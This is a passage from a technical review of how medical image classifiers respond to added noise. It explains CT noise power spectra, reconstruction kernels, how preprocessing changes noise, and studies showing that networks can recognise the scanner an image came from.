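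The study's advice on compression calls for caution because its text and table disagree. The text says the model stays 90% accurate when JPEG shrinks the files by up to 70%, but the table gives 86.1% for compression strength 70. For the strongest compression, the text gives more than 81% and the table 76.56%. The study also tested only one model, so it cannot show whether a model that does better under noise would do better under blur.

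Scores can differ even between two types of noise. In the wrist study, accuracy was 82.2% with separate noise in the red, green and blue channels and 77.3% with grey noise of the same σ. The model receives the same X-ray in all three channels, so separate noise partly cancels when the network combines them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared types of noise on classifiers that look for malaria in images of blood cells. Salt-and-pepper noise did little harm to any of them, while Gaussian noise was far more disruptive. At the mildest settings, the salt-and-pepper noise was, by calculation, at least two and a half times as large per pixel as the Gaussian noise, so its size cannot explain why it did less harm.

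### Where noise training helps more broadly

The trade-off found in photographs does not always hold. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, trained a ResNet50 on carefully tuned Gaussian and speckle noise. The model matched the best previous results on ImageNet-C as a whole, which includes faults absent from its training. That result is an average over many faults, so the model may still have become worse on some of them.

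Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, alternated clean and noisy training images and scaled down the updates from the noisy ones to keep training stable. They report better results on clean images, noisy images and images from new sources. According to their analysis, Gaussian noise makes attention-based networks less likely to pick up misleading large-scale features. This appears to conflict with the idea that noise training pushes a model towards low frequencies, though Yin and colleagues studied convolutional networks.

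The best medical example is a change of hospital. In *Noise Injection*, Mai and Hall (2025) trained a classifier to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia using only 509 chest X-rays from one Spanish network. They added Gaussian, speckle, Poisson and salt-and-pepper noise at random during training. On 849 X-rays from other sources in Germany and the United States, the average AUC over 31 runs rose from 0.827 to 0.879, and accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.2%. But on new images from the Spanish network, the AUC fell from 0.886 to 0.858.

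Mai and Hall emphasise that the gap between the two settings narrowed, but this was partly because the model scored lower on images from the training hospitals. The gap in specificity grew. The benefit also shrank when the COVID-19 and pneumonia images used for training came from unrelated hospitals, which let the model tell the classes apart by their source. Noise training did not remove such shortcuts. The study shows that training with noise can help a model at a new hospital, but it reports no noise scores, so it does not show whether the models that pass a noise test are the ones that do well there.

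In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained separate sets of pneumonia classifiers on noise, contrast change, blur, rotation and tilt. Each set improved under its own fault without losing accuracy on clean images, and training on a mixture helped when several faults occurred together. But they tested each single-fault classifier only on the fault it was trained on, so the results don't show whether the improvement transfers to other faults. Running the noise-trained classifiers on the blurred and low-contrast images would have shown whether the trade-off exists in chest X-rays.

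Some models that handle noise well also handle other image faults well. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), a vision transformer for small medical datasets stayed competitive under noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes, JPEG compression and missing patches. The supporting graphs show selected examples, and the study treats its average ranks as a coarse comparison.

Relying on low frequencies can be an advantage if the expected faults are at high frequencies. *RoMIA* describes a method for chest X-ray classifiers that read smartphone photographs of X-rays. Its developers trained on images with glare, interference stripes and tilt, fine-tuned with 500 images from another hospital, and removed some of the highest frequencies from each image before classifying it. They limited the removal so that the AUC on ordinary X-rays fell by no more than 0.005. Compared with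 standard models, the complete method improved the AUC on the photographs by 3% to 5% and cut misclassifications by 22.6% on average. The same filter would be a poor choice for mammograms because it could erase microcalcifications.

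## How scanners and reconstruction change the noise

The noise in a medical scan is rarely white. The detector and reconstruction software strengthen noise at some spatial frequencies and weaken it at others, by amounts that depend on the scanner, the dose and the software's settings. The effect is clearest in CT, where the standard reconstruction method amplifies fine noise and then smooths part of it away.

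### From photon counts to CT noise

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the patient from hundreds of angles and measures how many photons get through. If 400,000 photons start along a ray that crosses 30 cm of soft tissue, about 1,000 reach the detector. Photons arrive at random, so this count varies by about √1,000, or 32, which is 3%. Along a ray that crosses only 10 cm near the edge of the body, about 54,000 photons reach the detector, and the count varies by 0.4%.

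The scanner takes the logarithm of each count to get the total attenuation along the ray. *Adaptively Tuned Iterative Low Dose CT Image Denoising* gives the variance of these values as the sum of a term that grows exponentially with attenuation and a constant from the detector's electronics. The random errors of different detector elements are independent, so the noise in the readings from any one angle is close to white.

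Filtered back projection, the traditional reconstruction method, turns the readings into an image. It applies a high-pass filter to the readings from each angle, as *Application of Deep Learning Algorithm–Based Image Reconstruction* explains, and then smears them back across the image along the path of the rays. The filter is known as a ramp because it multiplies each wave by its frequency f. Without it the image would be badly blurred, because smearing from every angle piles up the coarse waves. Three operations colour the noise:

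- The ramp filter multiplies the noise power at frequency f by f².
- The reconstruction kernel multiplies each wave by a further factor H(f), which falls towards zero at high frequencies. The power changes by H(f)².
- Back projection puts the noise from each angle on one line through the centre of the image's frequency plane. These lines crowd together near the centre and spread apart further out, so the power per unit of area falls as 1/f.

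Together they give:

noise power at f ∝ f² × H(f)² × 1/f = f × H(f)²

CT noise therefore has almost no power at the lowest spatial frequencies, which appear as broad shading. Its power rises linearly with frequency, then falls where the kernel cuts off. Dolly, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Practical considerations for noise power spectra estimation for clinical CT scanners*, measured this shape on a Philips scanner.

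A hypothetical kernel shows how much the kernel's sharpness affects the noise. Let H(f) be a bell curve, wide enough for the noise to peak at a quarter of the image's frequency limit. About 26% of the noise energy is then above half the limit, compared with 80% for white noise. Doubling the width of H(f) moves the peak to half the limit, raises that share to about three quarters, and more than doubles σ. White noise therefore imitates noise from a sharp kernel reasonably well, except at the lowest frequencies, but imitates noise from a soft kernel poorly. A classifier that is sensitive mainly to fine detail would do worse under white noise than under equally strong noise from a soft-kernel scan.

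### Measuring the noise power spectrum

The noise power spectrum (NPS) gives the average noise power at each frequency, scaled so that images with different pixel sizes can share a graph. For a patch of Nₓ by N_y pixels, the two-dimensional formula is:

NPS(f) = (pₓp_y / NₓN_y) × average of |DFT(g − ḡ)|²

g is one scan of the patch and ḡ is the average of many identical scans, so g − ḡ is pure noise. DFT is the discrete Fourier transform, and pₓ and p_y are the width and height of a pixel in millimetres. CT brightness is measured in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000, so the spectrum is in HU² mm². The spectrum's integral over all frequencies is the noise variance, as *New adaptive statistical iterative reconstruction ASiR‐V* points out. For white noise with standard deviation σ, the formula gives σ² times the pixel area at every frequency. If σ is 20 HU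 and the pixels are 0.68 mm on each side, that is about 185 HU² mm².

A good estimate of ḡ takes on the order of 100 repeat scans, according to Dolly and colleagues. Patients cannot have that many, so physicists scan a phantom, an object built to imitate the body or a part of it. They usually take a shortcut that requires only two scans:

1. Scan the phantom twice with identical settings and subtract one image from the other. The phantom cancels and the noise remains.
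2. Cut the difference into patches, take the Fourier transform of each, and square the strength of every wave.
3. Average the squares over the patches and divide by two, because the difference contains the noise of both scans.
4. Average over all directions to get one curve from low to high frequency.

The last step can mislead readers about which frequencies hold most of the noise energy. White noise gives a flat curve, even though most of its energy is at high frequencies, because there are more waves at those frequencies. *Deep learning reconstruction for low‐dose thoracic CT of calcification inserts* corrects for this by multiplying the curve by 2πf.

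Dolly and colleagues tested the accuracy of such estimates by generating noise with a known spectrum and trying to recover that spectrum. With 50 patches of 128 by 128 pixels, the average error was below 1%. With 50 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the two-scan method was off by 4.0%, which fell to 1.6% with 300 patches. Small patches are still worth using on a real scan because CT noise varies from place to place. In their phantom, the noise was stronger at the centre, which X-rays must pass through more material to reach.

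If only one scan is available, an analyst can fit a smooth surface to each patch and subtract that instead. On the real phantom, this method overestimated the noise at spatial frequencies below about 0.15 cycles per millimetre. Errors at these low frequencies matter for a classifier that depends on broad structure, as the two New York mammogram classifiers did.

Carballeira, Cash and Robins (2026), in *AnatomIQ*, estimate the noise spectrum from a single patient scan. Their software picks the 16 most uniform patches of soft tissue. In one head and neck scan, the curve peaked at 0.066 cycles per millimetre and had more power in some directions than in others. In a uniform phantom, it peaked at 0.098 and was the same in all directions. The researchers attribute the patient's pattern to tissue texture. If they are right, the patient curve includes tissue as well as noise, and a tester who shaped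 artificial noise to match it would add imitation tissue texture on top of the real texture in the image.

### Iterative and learned reconstruction

Filtered back projection doesn't account for photon noise, so its images get grainier as the dose falls. Iterative reconstruction improves the image in repeated steps, using a model of the noise to suppress it, and learned reconstruction uses a trained neural network. Much of the suppression comes from making neighbouring pixels more alike, so the remaining noise usually has a lower frequency, and radiologists sometimes complain that the images look like plastic.

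*Image Quality Analysis of Photon-Counting CT Compared with Dual-Source CT* found that the noise peak moved to lower frequencies as the strength of iterative reconstruction increased, on one photon-counting scanner and one dual-source scanner. In *Efficient low‐dose CT image enhancement using MobileMamba‐UNet with wavelet‐enhanced long‐range modeling*, denoising software based on convolutional networks removed too much high-frequency noise and also moved the peak to lower frequencies.

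The shift is not universal, however. Meier, Somasundaram and Brady (2026), in *Dose‑dependent image quality behavior of recently introduced clinical deep learning CT reconstruction*, scanned a phantom at 12 doses on a Canon and a GE scanner. They computed the average frequency of the noise, weighted by its power, and divided it by the value for filtered back projection:

central frequency = ∫ f × NPS(f) df / ∫ NPS(f) df

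A ratio below 1 means coarser noise. For Canon's PIQE software, the ratio fell as the dose decreased, and it was lowest at the strongest settings. The ratio for GE's TrueFidelity changed much less with dose. It stayed below 1 for the standard and lung kernels but reached about 1.03 for the sharpest bone kernel. The highest ratio, 1.1, came from PIQE's body kernel at its weakest setting. Pixels in the PIQE images were half as wide as those in the filtered back projection images, so the PIQE images could hold finer noise, which may explain some of that increase.

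Meier and colleagues ran no statistical tests, and two of the three researchers receive funding from both manufacturers. But to imitate these scanners, a tester would need at least a separate noise spectrum for each product, kernel and strength, and also for each dose with PIQE.

The noise can also depend on the object in the scanner. *Voxelwise characterization of noise for a clinical photon-counting CT scanner* measured how unevenly the noise was distributed. In a plain water phantom, the unevenness was about 2.5% at almost any strength of iterative reconstruction. In a phantom with inserts of different materials, it rose from 5.4% with filtered back projection to 15.7% with full-strength iterative reconstruction for the smoother kernel, and from 2.9% to 9.2% for the sharper one. A noise spectrum measured in water would not show this increase, so the noise beside a rib or a blood vessel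 may differ from the noise in a uniform phantom, even on the same scanner with the same settings.

### X-ray images and MRI

An ordinary X-ray image needs no ramp filter. In most digital detectors, a layer of material converts the X-rays to light, which spreads a little before it reaches the pixels. This blurs the photon noise and weakens its high frequencies, while noise from the electronics stays nearly white. The photon noise that Jiu and colleagues added to chest X-rays had no such blur, so it was probably finer than real photon noise. The international standard IEC 62220-1-1 describes how to measure the noise spectrum. *Quantitative evaluation of a deep learning‐based noise reduction algorithm in digital radiography* follows it by dividing a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel square into 256 by 256 pixel patches and subtracting slow trends from each patch before the Fourier transform.

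MRI noise comes closest to white noise. Random electrical noise affects every value in k-space about equally, and the Fourier transform turns this into white noise in the image. Each pixel is then a complex number with a magnitude and a phase, but the scanner usually keeps only the magnitude, which makes the noise Rician. Smoothing or enlarging the image can colour the noise, and fast scans that skip part of k-space often have stronger noise in some regions than in others. A white-noise test is still more realistic for a plain MRI scan than for CT.

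### Scanner-shaped noise on a CT classifier

In *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness*, Peng, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested a CT classifier with noise that matched a scanner's measured spectrum, then checked the result with real repeat scans. The classifier, a small network, sorted CT slices into four body regions. The task was easy, and the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.7%.

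In each region of a life-size phantom, the researchers scanned one slice 20 times at 25 mAs, the lowest setting on their scanner. (mAs is the tube current multiplied by the exposure time, and dose is proportional to it.) Subtracting the average image from each scan left 20 samples of pure noise. They estimated a separate noise power spectrum for each 6.8 mm patch, filtered white noise to match it, and blended the patches into a full noise image. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the dose, so they multiplied the noise image by √(25/mAs) to simulate other settings.

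They added 1,000 of these noise images to each averaged slice. For comparison, they took 150 real scans of each slice at 25 mAs and 150 at 200 mAs, a common setting for high-quality scans. The table shows how often the answer differed from the one on the noise-free slice. The last column is an average over 100 other networks.

| Slice | Real scans, 25 mAs | Simulated, 12.5 mAs | Real scans, 25 mAs, average of 100 networks |
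|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck | 18% | 88.6% | 5.2% |
| Chest | 57.3% | 72.5% | 1.2% |
| Abdomen and pelvis | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legs and feet | 28.7% | 41.2% | 3.4% |

At 200 mAs, about 1% of the answers changed for the head and chest slices and none for the other two. The simulation agreed well with the scanner. For the chest slice at 25 mAs, simulated noise changed 59.6% of the answers and real scanner noise changed 57.3%. Statistical tests found no significant difference, although 150 scans are too few to rule out a gap of several percentage points.

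These rates apply to repeated scans of a single slice, so they do not mean that the network would misclassify 57% of chest scans. The chest slice was probably close to the network's boundary between chest and abdomen, since every label that changed in the real scans at 25 mAs changed to "abdomen".

Closeness to the boundary cannot fully explain why 59.6% of the 1,000 simulated copies crossed it. If noise only scattered the score evenly around its original value, it could push at most half of the copies across, so it must also have moved the average score towards "abdomen". This may be because the network had learned to treat noise as a sign of the abdomen, where a thick body makes CT images grainy. That would also fit the abdomen slice, whose classification never changed.

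Peng and colleagues then trained 100 networks with the same data and settings, differing only in the random steps of training. The networks were almost equally accurate on clean images. On the real scans at 25 mAs, 14 of them changed some answers and the other 86 changed none. By calculation, those 14 changed an average of about 37% of their answers on the head slice. A noise result for one network may not hold for a retrained version, even if the developer changed nothing on purpose.

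Retraining the network on the simulated noise that had caused misclassifications lowered the error rate for the chest slice from 57.3% to 15.3%, and a second round lowered it to zero. The test used the same phantom and scanner, so it does not show that the retrained network would resist other kinds of noise. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to small targets such as lung nodules, because sorting slices by body region relies on large features such as body shape.

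The study had no white-noise arm, so it cannot show whether testing with white noise would have revealed the same weakness. Adding one would have taken little work, since the simulation starts from white noise and the researchers could have skipped the filter and matched the overall strength. No published study seems to have compared white and scanner-shaped noise of equal strength on the same medical classifier. Such a comparison would show whether the difference theory predicts is large enough to matter in practice.

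### A change of kernel and a lung-nodule detector

A sharp reconstruction kernel changes the noise and also strengthens the fine detail of the anatomy, so adding noise, even with the right spectrum, imitates only part of the change. The preprint *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (Soliman, 2026) studied both effects on one lung-nodule detector. The detector marks and measures nodules but does not classify images, so the results are indirect evidence about classifiers.

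Some patients in a large US screening trial had two images computed from the same scan, one with a soft kernel and one with a sharp kernel. The detector found 155 nodules in both. Its diameter measurements differed by 0.27 mm on average between the two kernels. For 8 nodules (5.2%), switching kernels moved the measured diameter across 6 or 8 mm, the sizes at which the Fleischner guidelines change the recommended follow-up. The detector's confidence did not differ significantly between kernels (p = 0.22).

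In a larger group of 367 nodules from 110 patients, 12% of those between 6 and 10 mm changed category (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%), and none above 10 mm did. This analysis ignored changes smaller than 0.41 mm, which is how much measurements vary between repeat scans. The average shift of 0.27 mm is below that limit, so the kernel matters less than ordinary variation for a typical nodule, and the problem is confined to nodules close to a threshold.

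The finding on confidence is limited because the comparison included only nodules that the detector found in both images. It shows that confidence stayed steady for those nodules, but not whether changing the kernel causes the detector to miss others.

Soliman also altered about 180 scans from another collection by simulation, changing the dose, the kernel or the slice thickness one at a time to separate their effects. Added noise lowered the detector's confidence, mostly for nodules under 6 mm, but had no detectable effect on their measured size. The simulated kernel changed the measured size but not the confidence. The detector still rarely missed a nodule outright, so its loss of confidence is an early warning and does not show how many nodules it missed. A noise test alone would have found the detector's weakness on small nodules, but not that its size measurements depend on the kernel.

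However, the simulated kernel was a poor copy of the real one. It changed the diameter by about 1 mm, nearly four times the real shift of 0.27 mm, but changed the texture far too little. The real switch from soft to sharp changed the measured frequency content of the pixels about eight times as much as the simulation did, and it raised the high-frequency noise spectrum about fivefold. Adjusting the simulation's strength therefore could not correct both errors. Noise shaped to match repeat scans, as in Peng and colleagues' study, avoids guessing the spectrum but requires access to the scanner.

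The kernel affected the detector's internal numbers similarly across manufacturers. Soliman recorded these numbers for 737 nodules from GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba scanners, each under a soft and a sharp kernel. The average change from soft to sharp pointed in nearly the same direction for all four manufacturers, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.96 (1 means identical directions). A simple program trained to recognise the kernel on three manufacturers' scans also worked on the fourth's, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98, about as good as when it was trained on scans from the same manufacturer.

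This suggests that a test of kernel changes on one make of scanner could be informative about other makes. But the program first subtracted each manufacturer's average, so applying it to a new make requires some images from that make. The result also concerns the detector's internal numbers, and does not show that measured diameters shift by the same amount on every scanner.

Soliman also tried to identify the reconstruction from the pixels alone, using four features: noise strength, edge sharpness, the ratio of high to low frequencies, and the correlation between neighbouring pixels. This "fingerprint" separated the two kernels in patients with an AUC of about 0.95. In a phantom, it distinguished filtered back projection from iterative reconstruction with an AUC of 0.91 when the iterative reconstruction was set to 30% strength, and 0.99 at 70%. It might also help hospitals monitor their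 scans.

DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, has a tag for the kernel. In the phantom images that tag was "STANDARD" for both methods, although their noise differed, so a tester who groups scans by that tag alone may mix several noise spectra. Soliman's conclusion that metadata cannot reveal the state of the scan goes too far, because the tag is meant to record the kernel, not the strength of iterative reconstruction, and the soft and sharp kernels in the patient images have different names, B30f and B80f.

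### A cleared aneurysm detector across doses

Goelz, Laudani and colleagues (2025) report one of the few product tests on real scanners in *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose*. They tested software from Aidoc that flags aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on CT scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it for aneurysms larger than 5 mm, but the Berlin hospital in the study used it under European CE marking without a size limit.

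The researchers scanned a head phantom with three artificial aneurysms at 21 doses, from 0.47 to 20.09 mGy. The calculated noise at the lowest dose is about 6.5 times as strong as at the highest. They reconstructed images with both filtered back projection and the hospital's usual iterative method, with three scans for each combination of dose and method, or 126 in all.

| Aneurysm | Size | Found with iterative reconstruction (of 63) | Found with filtered back projection (of 63) |
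|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cerebral artery | 4 mm | 60 | 57 |
| Anterior communicating artery | 4 mm | 52 | 42 |
| Basilar artery | 2 mm | 3 | 0 |

With iterative reconstruction, the software found both 4 mm aneurysms in every scan at 8 mGy and above. At lower doses it often missed the one in the anterior communicating artery, which is next to bone. It marked no false aneurysms, but at 2 and 3 mGy it raised four false alarms for a blocked artery across the two methods. All three aneurysms were smaller than those the FDA cleared the software to detect, so the misses do not show that it fails at its cleared task.

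The reconstruction method seemed to affect the software but not the neuroradiologists. The five neuroradiologists gave the two methods similar ratings for image quality, and they could see all three aneurysms at every dose above 2 mGy. The software found the aneurysm near the bone in ten fewer scans with filtered back projection than with the other method, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The two methods differ in both the strength and the colour of their noise, so the study cannot show which was responsible. The neuroradiologists also had an easier task than the software, because they knew where to look.

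Filtered back projection also caused misses at 15 and 19 mGy, even though the noise is weak at those doses. Goelz and colleagues suggest that the software's training data included too few such images. The misses could also be due to chance, since each dose had only three scans and results were consistent at 16, 17, 18 and 20 mGy. If the effect is real, no test that only adds noise would find it, because the failure appears when the noise decreases.

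Goelz and colleagues declare that three of the researchers own shares in PhantomX, the company that made the phantom. Two of the three also hold patents, and one of those two works for the company part-time. They have a financial reason to favour testing with phantoms, though the scans are public and others can check them.

The product also includes an automatic check that should reject unsuitable scans before analysis. The check accepted all 126 scans, including the six at 0.47 mGy, in which the software found no aneurysm.

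## How scanner-specific image statistics affect the result

A noise test adds noise to images that already contain noise from the scanner, so the same test can be severe for one scanner and mild for another. Preprocessing between the scanner and the network then changes the noise again. If most patients with the disease were scanned on a different machine from the healthy ones, scanner noise can also help a classifier reach the right answer for the wrong reason, and adding noise to the images is a poor way to find this problem.

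### The same noise on a quiet and a noisy scanner

When two sources of noise are independent, their variances add. If a scanner's own noise has standard deviation σ₀ and the tester adds noise of strength σ, then

total noise = √(σ₀² + σ²)

Suppose one CT scanner produces images with 10 HU of noise and another produces images with 30 HU, and a tester adds 20 HU of random noise to both. Total noise rises from 10 to 22.4 HU in the first scanner's images, a factor of 2.24, and from 30 to 36.1 HU in the second's, a factor of 1.20.

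The scanner's effect on the test result depends on the metric. Added noise moves a linear classifier's score by the same typical amount, σ‖g‖, on both scanners, so the number of changed answers may be similar. The AUC depends on how much the scores of diseased and healthy patients overlap, and the noisy scanner has already caused some overlap. As an invented example, suppose each HU of noise scatters the score by one point, differences between patients scatter it by 20 points, and diseased patients score 50 points higher on average. The added noise then lowers the AUC from 0.94 to 0.88 on the quiet scanner and from 0.84 to 0.80 on the noisy one. The classifier loses about twice as much AUC on the quiet scanner but still works better there, so reporting only the loss would make the noisy scanner look like the safer choice.

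The result also depends on how noisy the network's training images were. An image with 36 HU of noise is probably not unusual for a network trained on images with 30 HU, but a network trained on images with 10 HU may never have received one with 22 HU.

A tester who knows each scanner's noise can make the test equally severe by multiplying the noise by the same factor r everywhere:

added noise = σ₀√(r² − 1)

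Doubling the image noise requires adding 17.3 HU of noise on the quiet scanner and 52.0 HU on the noisy one. In CT, doubling the noise corresponds to scanning at about a quarter of the dose.

### Signal and noise in each frequency band

Two scans can have the same total amount of noise but at different frequencies. In the hypothetical example from the discussion of CT noise, the soft kernel leaves 26% of the noise energy above half the image's frequency limit, and the sharp kernel leaves about 75% there. Suppose the hospital used a higher dose for the sharp-kernel scan, so both scans have 20 HU of noise. A tester then adds 20 HU of white noise to each scan, and 80% of the added energy is in that upper frequency range.

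| Frequency range | Noise with the soft kernel | Increase | Noise with the sharp kernel | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below half the limit | 17.2 → 19.4 HU | 1.13 times | 10.0 → 13.4 HU | 1.34 times |
| Above half the limit | 10.2 → 20.6 HU | 2.02 times | 17.3 → 24.9 HU | 1.44 times |
| All frequencies | 20.0 → 28.3 HU | 1.41 times | 20.0 → 28.3 HU | 1.41 times |

The total increase is identical, but the fine noise doubles in the soft-kernel scan and rises by less than half in the sharp one.

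The anatomy makes the difference larger. Let A(f) be the power of the anatomy at frequency f before the kernel, and N(f) the power of the noise. The kernel multiplies both by H(f)², so it leaves their ratio unchanged. The tester's white noise, with power W, arrives after the kernel and escapes this filtering:

signal-to-noise ratio = A(f)H(f)² / (N(f)H(f)² + W) = A(f) / (N(f) + W/H(f)²)

At a frequency where the soft kernel has H(f)² = 0.1, the added noise does as much damage as noise ten times as powerful would where H(f)² = 1. A classifier that depends on fine detail could therefore fail the test on soft-kernel scans and pass it on sharp ones, even if both contained the same usable detail before the noise was added.

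### Resizing, normalisation and the order of the steps

Most networks take small images, so software shrinks the scan first. If the software averages blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, the standard deviation of white noise falls to a quarter, because each block averages 16 independent noise values. Noise with σ = 0.20 therefore reaches the network at 0.05 if it is added before shrinking, and at 0.20 if it is added afterwards.

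Whether noise is added before or after resizing also changes the comparison between scanners. If both scanners' noise is white, shrinking the images reduces it from 10 to 2.5 HU on the quiet scanner and from 30 to 7.5 HU on the noisy one. Adding 20 HU of noise after shrinking then multiplies the noise by 8.1 on the quiet scanner and 2.8 on the noisy one, compared with 2.24 and 1.20 if it is added before. An X-ray image from a detector 2,048 pixels wide has to shrink twice as far as one from a detector 1,024 pixels wide, so noise added before resizing is half as strong when it reaches the network.

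These figures assume that the software averages pixels. If it keeps every fourth pixel instead, the noise stays at full strength, and some of the fine noise turns into coarse noise. *The K-Space Signature* (Raciti, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of resampling brain MRI scans onto a common grid. Lanczos interpolation, which preserves edges well, weakened only the highest frequencies, and B-spline interpolation gave a similar spectrum. Linear interpolation weakened high frequencies much more. Nearest-neighbour resampling, which copies the closest pixel, created jagged edges and so added high-frequency power that was not in the scan.

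Intensity normalisation puts pixel values on a common scale. If a CT program maps a range of 400 HU to 0 to 1, noise of 20 HU becomes 0.05. With a range of 1,500 HU, which is often used for lungs, it becomes 0.013.

Other programs divide each image by its own standard deviation. If one image has a standard deviation of 40 units and another has 100, noise of 0.2 added after normalisation corresponds to 8 original units in the first and 20 in the second. If the tester instead adds noise of 20 units to both images before normalisation, the noise increases the standard deviation that the program divides by. The anatomy then loses 11% of its contrast in the first image and 2% in the second, so the result also reflects how the classifier responds to a mild loss of contrast.

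Clipping can remove all noise from parts of an image. In *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) clipped abdominal CT values to between −300 and +300 HU before normalising them. Moderate noise added before this clipping would disappear from the air around the patient, because air is far below −300 HU. Noise added after clipping would also appear in the air, which has no grain in images normally processed by that pipeline.

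To imitate a noisier scanner, the tester should add noise at the image's original size, before preprocessing. Adding it afterwards measures the network's own sensitivity to noise, which is useful to a developer but harder to relate to any scanner. A noise score is hard to interpret without knowing when the tester added the noise.

### Spectral groups in chest X-rays

Halimi and colleagues looked for a link between image statistics and performance without adding any noise. They trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect atelectasis, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) or pleural effusion. They trained each network on about 39,000 images from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and tested it on CheXpert and three other collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, PadChest from Spain, and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Every test set had equal numbers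 of images with and without the finding.

They summarised each image by its radially averaged spectrum. This takes the Fourier transform F of the image and averages the strength of the waves on each ring of equal frequency:

P(r) = average of |F(u, v)| over all waves with √(u² + v²) = r

To compare images i and j, they used the correlation distance:

d(i, j) = 1 − corr(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)

The distance is 0 when the two curves have the same shape, even if one image is brighter or has more contrast overall. K-medoids clustering then picked K typical images and assigned every other image to the closest one.

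AUC varied more between spectral groups than between matched random groups for every K from 2 to 10. Its standard deviation, averaged over 50 repeats, was at times almost twice as large. When the groups were based on ordinary (Euclidean) distance, which also counts overall strength, AUC varied little more than it did between random groups. This suggests that the shape of the spectrum matters more than its total power.

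In a second experiment, the researchers searched for unusual images within each collection. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each image as its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. They stopped when the distance between groups reached the median distance between pairs of images, then pooled all groups of fewer than ten images into one outlier group. The table shows the AUC for the whole test set and then for the outlier group, with the latter derived from the published differences.

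| Finding | PadChest | MIMIC-CXR | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.888 → 0.931 | 0.739 → 0.530 | 0.778 → 0.737 |
| Consolidation | 0.848 → 0.776 | 0.765 → 0.575 | 0.793 → 0.772 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.920 → 0.956 | 0.787 → 0.660 | 0.835 → 0.645 |

The outlier group did worse in seven comparisons and better in two. On CheXpert, where the networks had trained, the outliers did not stand out much. Halimi and colleagues present the method as a way to predict reliability without labelled failures, but on PadChest an unusual spectrum twice coincided with better performance. A hospital could use the method to choose images for closer checking, but not to decide which answers to reject.

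The spectral method outperformed two established detectors of unusual images. Halimi and colleagues compare the average size of the AUC difference, which was 0.103 for the spectral method and 0.077 and 0.053 for the other two. This measure also counts improvements in AUC as successes. The spectral method still does better when the average is calculated with the signs included. The AUC of its outliers was 0.086 lower on average, compared with 0.025 and 0.032 lower for the other two.

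All these comparisons are less reliable when the groups are small. If the true AUC is 0.80, an estimate from 20 diseased and 20 healthy images has a standard error of about 0.07. In a group of that size, the drops of about 0.2 are hard to dismiss as chance, but the drop of 0.021 for consolidation in the NIH set could easily be due to chance.

The results show an association between spectrum and performance, but the researchers did not use scanner labels, so the groups may reflect patients, positioning or image processing as much as scanners. For example, a large patient scatters more X-rays, which changes the spectrum and also makes disease harder to see. The collections pooled in the first experiment also differed in AUC (for atelectasis, from 0.739 in MIMIC-CXR to 0.888 in PadChest), which could explain part of the spread.

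For pleural effusion in the NIH set, AUC was between 0.824 and 0.863 in every age group, in both sexes, and in images taken from the front or the back. None of these factors alone could therefore account for an outlier AUC of 0.645. The researchers report this comparison for only one finding in one collection.

The groups may also have little to do with noise. The spectrum formula uses no logarithm, so the lowest frequencies, which are by far the strongest in a chest X-ray, should dominate the correlation. Two images that differed only in their level of white noise would probably end up in the same group. Halimi and colleagues also scaled all images to a height of 224 pixels, although they warn that resizing changes high frequencies. Images of different original sizes shrink by different factors, which weakens their argument that treating every image alike preserves the relative differences.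 Changing the spectra of well-classified images to match those of the outliers would show whether the spectrum itself causes the errors.

### Networks that recognise the scanner

A classifier can use scanner texture as a shortcut only if the texture identifies the scanner, and recent studies strongly suggest that it often does. Soliman's fingerprint for CT kernels is one example. Raciti and colleagues studied 1,200 brain MRI scans, split equally between GE, Philips and Siemens, with two scanner models from each. They took the logarithm of each scan's power spectrum and subtracted an average spectrum to remove shared anatomy. A network trained on the remainder identified the scanner model in 64% to 74% of cases, depending on which scans went into the average, compared with 17% by chance. It identified the manufacturer in about 99% of cases, though magnetic field strength may have helped, because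 both Siemens models were 3 tesla and one Philips model was 1.5 tesla.

This signature persisted after linear interpolation, which removes much of the high-frequency power, so it was not confined to the finest spatial scales. It disappeared only with nearest-neighbour resampling.

*A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) describes images of a single phantom taken on 13 CT scanners, with doses and settings as similar as possible. The features that pretrained networks computed from these images still clustered by manufacturer, and different reconstruction methods on one scanner formed separate clusters. Differences between patients cannot explain these results, because every image showed the same phantom. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports a similar problem in pathology. The outputs of most of the five models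 tested grouped slides by the scanner that digitised them rather than by specimen.

*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that a simple program could identify where a brain MRI came from using the output of an untrained network, or even the raw image, so pretraining is not the only source of this information. "Site" in that study includes differences in patients and scan settings as well as scanners. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that such differences can outweigh the clinical signal in models of functional MRI, and that correcting for them does not necessarily strengthen that signal.

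### From recognising the scanner to using it

A network may be able to recognise a scanner without its diagnosis depending on the scanner. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. The researchers found that four devices of the same model differed in sensor noise, laser energy and broken sensors.

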